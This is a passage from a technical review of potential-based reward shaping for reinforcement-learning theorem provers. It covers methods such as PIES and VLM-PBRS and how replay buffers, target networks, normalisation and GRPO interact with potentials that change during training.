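A fixed potential doesn't have this problem, because its scores act as starting values. A potential that starts at 0 contains no advice at the start of training, when the learner has learned the least.

### Adding advice to the choice and fading it out

Behboudian and colleagues replaced the method with policy invariant explicit shaping, or PIES. The learner's own table Q now learns from the task reward alone. A second table still learns from the negated advice, but it affects only the choice of action, which is the one with the highest

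Q_t(s, a) − ξ_tΦ_t(s, a).

The minus sign turns the negated advice back into encouragement. The weight ξ starts at 1 and drops by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on, the agent is an ordinary Sarsa learner and converges under the usual conditions. By Bahrpeyma's distinction, this method guides action choice rather than shaping the reward, despite its name. HyperTree Proof Search and AlphaProof similarly use their critics to guide search, but they do not fade the critic out.

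In the four-square grid, PIES found the optimal policy with either expert. Good advice sped it up only slightly because the task is easy. In the 20-by-20 grid and a version of cart-pole, PIES learned faster than both the unadvised learner and the corrected 2015 method.

The drawback is that someone has to choose C. With the expert who wrongly offers 0.4 for `simp`, and with both tables already accurate, the prover compares 0.5 + 0.4ξ with 0.8, so it picks the worse tactic as long as ξ is above 0.75. It does this for 13 episodes when C = 50 and for two when C = 5. But a small C also discards good advice early. In the four-square grid, Behboudian and colleagues tried values of 5, 10, 20 and 50, and used 5 for the bad expert and 50 for the good one. The best values were 100 in the larger grid and 200 in cart-pole.

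They picked these values by comparing learning curves on the same tasks, so the reported gains include the benefit of knowing how good the advice was. A prover's designer often won't know how good a new critic is, and repeating a full training run for several values of C may take too much compute. The critic may also be reliable for algebra and poor for topology, but a single schedule fades its advice on both at the same rate.

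In tests by Forbes and colleagues, PIES was one of the three methods that failed to beat a plain exploration bonus in Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers argue that a shaping method for a task with such sparse rewards should be able to keep giving rewards for as long as they are useful. Their own method, ADOPS, changes the bonus only when the learner's value estimates imply that it would make a suboptimal action look best or an optimal one look worse than another. It changes the bonus just enough to prevent this, and it did outperform the plain bonus in that game. The ideal version of the rule uses the true optimal values, but a real learner has only its critics' estimates, so a prover that used ADOPS to control an unreliable critic would also need a reliable one.

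### How to tell whether a critic is safe

A critic is safe as an ordinary potential only if the number the program subtracts when the prover leaves a state does not depend on the tactic the prover picks there. To test this, a designer can freeze the critic, apply two different tactics from the same proof state, and check that the subtracted term is identical. The designer can also compare whole attempts. If the potential is 0 at every ending, the discounted shaping rewards should add up to the same total for every attempt at the same theorem.

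The critics in HyperTree Proof Search and AlphaProof meet this condition because they score goals or proof states. A network that takes a candidate tactic as input does not meet it, nor does the policy's log-probability for the chosen tactic. Adding such a score directly to the reward, without taking differences, does not solve the problem. *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that added rewards of αQ(s, a) or α log π(a | s), where α is a constant and π the policy, do not telescope and may change the optimal policy.

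A designer who has only a tactic-scoring critic can still build a state potential from it, for example by scoring all the candidate tactics before the prover chooses and using the highest score as Φ(s). In the two-tactic example that score is 0.7, and the last row of the table shows that the resulting shaped values are in the right order.

Another way is to treat a tactic's score as the score of the state it leads to. This works in Kim and Yun's model, where the state is the text of the proof so far and a tactic extends it. Each text has exactly one last tactic, so the score for applying a tactic to a text is also a score for the longer text. If the starting state has a potential of 0.6, `induction n` gets an immediate reward of 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.1 and `simp` gets 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so the tactic the critic scores higher gets the higher reward. When the state is a list of open goals, two different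 tactics may lead to the same list with different scores. Storing the score of the tactic that led to the list keeps the totals correct, but a prover that observes only the goals may then receive different rewards for applying the same tactic to the same goals.

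## Potentials retrained during learning: stored experience and mixed critic versions

Storing each state's score on arrival keeps an attempt's total correct even if the critic changes. But many learners keep the attempt's steps in a replay buffer, a store of past experience, and train on random samples from it long after the attempt ends. By the time a step is sampled, a newer critic may give different scores to the states before and after it than the old critic did, so the designer has to decide which scores the shaping reward should use.

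### A potential learned from pairs of images

Müller and Kudenko, who also ran the 2025 study of shifted potentials, faced this decision in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, which appeared in June 2026. Their method, VLM-PBRS, trains simulated robot arms. It gets its potential from a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. The model compares two camera images and picks the one closer to a goal such as "Open a drawer." A smaller network then learns to give each image a number r that fits these preferences, with the probability of preferring image A to image B equal to

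e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

The potential is 0 at terminal states and 0.9/(1 + e^−r) elsewhere, so it stays between 0 and 0.9. Because reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, the upper limit keeps the shaped reward for that step positive.

After 10,000 steps of unguided exploration, the program requests 20 new comparisons every 4,000 steps, then retrains the network and recomputes the shaping rewards in the replay buffer. The buffer holds 200,000 steps, so without the recomputation, a full buffer would contain rewards from about 50 versions of the potential.

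Four of the tasks came from the Meta-World benchmark (pressing a button and opening a window, a drawer and a door). Three came from Franka Kitchen (opening a microwave, flipping a light switch and turning a stove knob). The task reward was 1 for each step with the object in its goal position and 0 otherwise. Müller and Kudenko compared VLM-PBRS with this sparse reward alone, with a hand-designed dense reward, and with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses the learned score, rather than its change, as the reward. They added the task reward to RL-VLM-F's score to make the comparison fair, and trained each method five times per task.

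VLM-PBRS learned faster than the sparse reward alone on all seven tasks. The gain was slight for the drawer and the door, where about 48% of the model's labels were correct, no better than chance. On the other five tasks, accuracy ranged from 55% for the window to 75% for the microwave. VLM-PBRS also beat the hand-designed reward on the button task. RL-VLM-F did about as well as VLM-PBRS on the window and the microwave, but it interfered with learning good policies for the button, the stove knob and the light switch.

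A harsher test on the door task replaced the vision-language model with a labeller of fixed accuracy, with 20 runs per setting. Clear gains began at 60% accuracy. When most labels were wrong, the learner tended to start more slowly than with the sparse reward, but it still learned, even when every label was wrong. The 2015 advice method failed this kind of test, so this is good evidence that the recomputed potential did not change the goal the robot learned.

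The experiments give weaker evidence about what caused the faster learning. The sparse and dense baselines had replay buffers of 1,000,000 steps, five times as large as the one in VLM-PBRS, so the methods differed in more than shaping. The difference in buffer size might also help explain why even potentials trained on wrong labels outperformed the sparse reward. Müller and Kudenko suggest that those potentials encouraged exploration. They did not compare recomputing the stored rewards with leaving them unchanged.

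### Three treatments of a stored step

Suppose γ = 1 and, when the prover attempted the short proof of "q and p", the critic scored the three unfinished states 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. After further training, it scores them 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The table shows three ways to compute the shaping reward for the first tactic, `intro h`, and how each affects the total for the attempt.

| Treatment | Reward for `intro h` | Total for the attempt | Theorem that applies |
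|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both old scores | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | −0.2 | Devlin and Kudenko (2012) |
| Recompute both scores | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | −0.6 | Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) |
| Recompute only the arrival score | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | +0.1 | None |

Keeping both scores preserves the rewards the prover originally received. Recomputing both replaces those rewards with the ones it would have received under the current critic. Either way, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the negative of the theorem's score.

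If the program recomputes only the arrival score, each intermediate state adds to the total the amount by which its score has risen since the attempt. Here the second state adds 0.3 and the third adds 0, raising the total from −0.2 to +0.1. An attempt that began with `constructor` and passed only through states with unchanged scores would still total −0.2. The learner would therefore favour proofs through states whose scores have risen, and every retraining would change the size of the bonus. Recomputing only the departure score would penalize those proofs instead.

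This mistake is easy to make because Q-learning with neural networks usually takes the value of the current state from the main network and the value of the next state from a target network, a copy of the main network that is updated more slowly. A programmer who takes the two potentials from the same two networks mixes critic versions at every step. Bahrpeyma adds that returns computed over several steps need the same care, because mixing versions anywhere in the window can stop the scores from cancelling.

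### The disputed guarantee

Müller and Kudenko cite the 2012 theorem to argue that VLM-PBRS preserves the optimal policies while its potential changes. In August 2026, Bahrpeyma listed this claim as reported but not independently verified, and left the method out of the review's count of methods with an exact guarantee. The published description says that the program recomputes the stored rewards, but doesn't specify whether it recomputes both scores. If it recomputes only one, no theorem applies. If it recomputes both, the 1999 theorem applies to the current potential, but the 2012 theorem doesn't, because it concerns rewards that use the scores from the time of the attempt.

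The pseudocode gives some reason to think that the program recomputes both potentials. It stores only the combined reward for each step, so the buffer has no old potential to mix with a new one. But any recomputation needs the task reward, which the pseudocode doesn't store separately, so the pseudocode cannot be a complete account of the program.

If the program recomputes both scores, the conclusion about optimal policies is right, even though the cited theorem is the wrong one. Each version of the potential defines a shaped problem with the same optimal policies as the original task, so retraining doesn't change which policies are optimal. Neither theorem shows that the learner will find an optimal policy while the shaped problem keeps changing.

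The theorem also requires a potential of 0 at the end of each episode. These episodes end only when time runs out, and the robot's observations do not include the time remaining. With γ = 0.99 and 500 steps, as in Meta-World, the discounted final potential is at most 0.9 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so an error there would hardly matter. In a prover with γ = 1, discounting would not reduce the error.

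### Why the learner's target still moves

Suppose the learner has found the correct shaped values in the short proof under the old critic. The whole proof earns 1, so the value of `intro h` is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the best value in the second state is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The program then recomputes both scores for every stored step with the new critic. The reward for `intro h` becomes 0.2, so the learner's new target for it is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. But the correct value under the new critic is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which the learner can reach only after the second state's value has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2. Even though the proof itself hasn't changed, such corrections may have to pass back through many states if it is long.

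By Wiewiora's equivalence, a shaped learner with estimates Q behaves like an unshaped one with estimates Q + Φ. When the program retrains the potential and recomputes the rewards, Q stays the same but Φ changes. The equivalent unshaped estimate for `intro h` rises from the correct value, 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, to 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. Each retraining adds the change in the critic's score for a state to the equivalent unshaped estimate of every action in that state.

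Retraining the potential early in training can help, because the learner's estimates are poor and the critic may supply better ones. Later, it can spoil estimates that were already accurate. This suggests retraining often at first, then less often, and stopping well before training ends. VLM-PBRS retrains at a constant rate, and Müller and Kudenko acknowledge that the frequent changes in reward may hinder convergence.

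Keeping the old scores also gives the learner an unsteady target, because a batch from the buffer then contains rewards from many versions of the critic. As with any changing critic, the learner may misrank two tactics that it tried under different versions. Replay prolongs the error because the learner keeps training on the old steps until they leave the buffer.

Recomputing both scores prevents this error because the same number is subtracted from every tactic in a state. It looks like the better choice for a value-based learner with a large buffer, if the critic takes little enough compute to run. In a million-step run of VLM-PBRS, rescoring the whole buffer at each retraining means scoring about 45 million images with the small network.

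Bahrpeyma distinguishes three things a designer might want from stored rewards: scores that cancel, an accurate record of what the learner received, and a stable training target. No way of storing the rewards provides all three without some drawback, and the review found no controlled study of which matters most in practice.

*Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a failure of this kind in a system that changes the weights of its potential after every episode, so a reward stored at episode 1,000 no longer matches the learner's objective at episode 5,000. The shaping rewards were only about 5% as large as the base reward, so they are unlikely to have overwhelmed the task, and the paper attributes the failure to the changing rewards. But we can't tell from the size of the rewards how much of the damage came from outdated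 entries in the buffer and how much from updates too fast for the learner. The paper describes a formal bound on the error, in terms of weight drift and the age of the stored data, as an open problem.

### Emptying the buffer, target networks and normalisation

As one remedy, Bahrpeyma proposes updating the potential only at set intervals and emptying the buffer each time, so that all the stored rewards come from one potential. In VLM-PBRS, this would leave the learner with at most 4,000 steps to train on instead of 200,000. It would be even more wasteful in a prover, where successful attempts at hard theorems are rare. Limiting how far the potential can change at each update keeps the old data but only reduces the mismatch.

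Emptying the buffer does not solve the problem if the target network still reflects the old potential. In VLM-PBRS, the target network moves towards the main network at every second training update, by 0.5% of the way in Meta-World and 0.1% in Franka Kitchen. If the learner makes one update per step, the target network from one retraining still has a weight of about 14% at the next retraining in Franka Kitchen, and almost none in Meta-World. A designer could avoid the lag by refreshing the target network soon after each retraining, once the main network has adjusted.

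Reward normalisation can also stop the scores from cancelling. Many training programs divide rewards by a running estimate of their spread. Suppose a state has a potential of 0.5, and the divisor rises from 1 to 1.25 between the prover's arrival and its next tactic. The prover gains 0.5 on arrival but loses only 0.4 on departure, which leaves a bonus of 0.1 even though the critic has not changed. Dividing every reward in a training batch by the same number avoids this.

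The same problem arises when a designer gradually changes the strength of the shaping. Bahrpeyma points out that multiplying the whole shaping reward by a changing weight w does not preserve the guarantee. The weight has to be part of the potential, which gives

F = γw_{k+1}Φ(next state) − w_kΦ(current state).

Each state's score then has the same weight on arrival and on departure.

### What the two provers store

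HyperTree Proof Search uses provers to search for proofs and trainers to update the network. For the Lean experiments, Lample and colleagues used 200 provers and 32 trainers. The provers work asynchronously and periodically fetch new weights, so their results can come from different versions of the network. The trainers store these results in two finite queues, one with goals and tactics to train the policy and one with goals and target scores to train the critic. When a queue is full, each new entry replaces the oldest. The trainers sample uniformly from the queues.

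Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaProof's replay buffer holds 60 million pairs of proof states and tactics in its main training phase. Both systems store search results to imitate or predict, so shaping rewards would be an addition to either.

HyperTree Proof Search already trains its critic on targets from different versions of that critic, because the targets for unsolved goals depend on the scores of whichever version the prover was using. An outdated target can make the critic less accurate, but it doesn't change the reward for a proof.

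To add shaping, a designer would have to store the next proof state, the task reward, the number of tactics left and whether the attempt ended there, along with the current state and tactic. The program could then recompute the potentials of both states whenever the potential function changed. For AlphaProof, scoring 60 million states once would take as many evaluations as about 15,000 training batches of 4,096, or 1.5% of the million batches in the main phase. This would be practical a few times per run, but not after every update.

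It would be simpler to keep a separate, frozen copy of the critic as the potential and replace it only occasionally. The search could still use the newest weights. Lample and colleagues found that reloading the model more often led to faster learning and better final performance, so slowing every update down to suit the shaping would probably be costly. (Their comparison reloaded the policy and the critic together, so it does not show how much a fresh critic contributed.)

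A separate copy would also protect the potential from changes meant for the policy. AlphaProof's policy and value head share an encoder, and training gives the policy loss 1,000 times the weight of the value loss. Adapting the encoder to propose tactics could therefore shift a state's score, even if the critic had learned nothing new about that state.

### Comparing attempts scored by different critics

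Training methods such as GRPO use fresh attempts instead of a replay buffer. Bahrpeyma notes that these methods avoid outdated stored rewards, although their targets still move. With asynchronous provers, one batch can contain attempts scored by different versions of the critic, even if the critic is frozen during each attempt.

Suppose the critic supplies a potential like AlphaProof's negative tactic count, with γ = 1. A proof earns a reward of 1, a failure earns 0, and the potential is 0 whenever an attempt ends. One version of the critic gives the theorem a potential of −10, and the next version gives it −14. A successful attempt under the first version has a shaped return of 1 + 10 = 11, while a failed attempt under the second has a higher return of 0 + 14 = 14.

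If these two attempts form a GRPO group, their average is 12.5, so the success gets an advantage of −1.5 and the failure gets +1.5. Training then makes the failed attempt's tactics more likely. This happens because the comparison mixes two different offsets, even though the shaping is valid within each attempt.

If critics are assigned to attempts at random, the opposite pairing is equally common. A success under the second version returns 15 and a failure under the first returns 10, so the success gets +2.5. Over both pairings, successes average +0.5, the same as without shaping, and the mixture adds only noise. But GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns the −1.5 into −1 and the +2.5 into +1. Successes then average 0, so the prover learns nothing from these groups of two. Larger groups would lose less of the signal.

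The critic version that scores an attempt may also depend on which policy made the attempt. In HyperTree Proof Search, the policy and critic share weights, so a prover with a newer critic also has a newer policy. If a designer applied GRPO to such a system without correcting for which policy made each attempt, training would favour whatever the policy whose critic has the higher offset does more often.

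Mixed versions would be common in both systems. During the first day of one Lean run by Lample and colleagues, the provers attempted each competition problem in the training set about 250 times, roughly once every six minutes, while they kept loading new weights. AlphaProof starts each theorem with a search budget of 250 simulations and raises it by 17% after each failure, up to a limit of 16,000. The budget reaches that limit after 27 failures, and the critic would change many times during that period.

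One remedy is to store the theorem's score with each attempt and add it back before comparing attempts. The success becomes 11 − 10 = 1 and the failure 14 − 14 = 0. This recovers the task reward exactly, so shaping again has no effect on basic GRPO.

Adding back the theorem's score is more useful when training credits each tactic with the rewards that follow it. Suppose two successful attempts at a theorem, each shaped by a different critic, pass through the same later state. The first critic scores the theorem −10 and the later state −5, and the second scores them −14 and −9. The shaped returns from the later state are 6 and 10, and adding back the theorem's scores gives −4 in both cases. If the second critic had scored the later state −6, the results would be −4 and −7. The correction removes a uniform shift between critics, but not a difference in how much progress they estimate between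 the theorem and the later state.

The other remedy is to compare attempts only when the same version of the critic scored them. This removes both problems but makes the groups smaller. If a prover succeeds 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight contain no success, compared with 66% of groups of four. If every attempt in a group fails, the task rewards are all equal and don't show which attempt was better.

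A scheduler can avoid that loss by assigning one version of the potential to the whole group before the attempts begin. HyperTree Proof Search already has a controller that chooses which theorems the provers attempt. If shaping were added, the controller could send the potential's version number with the theorem, and each prover would use that version to compute the shaping reward while searching with its newest weights.
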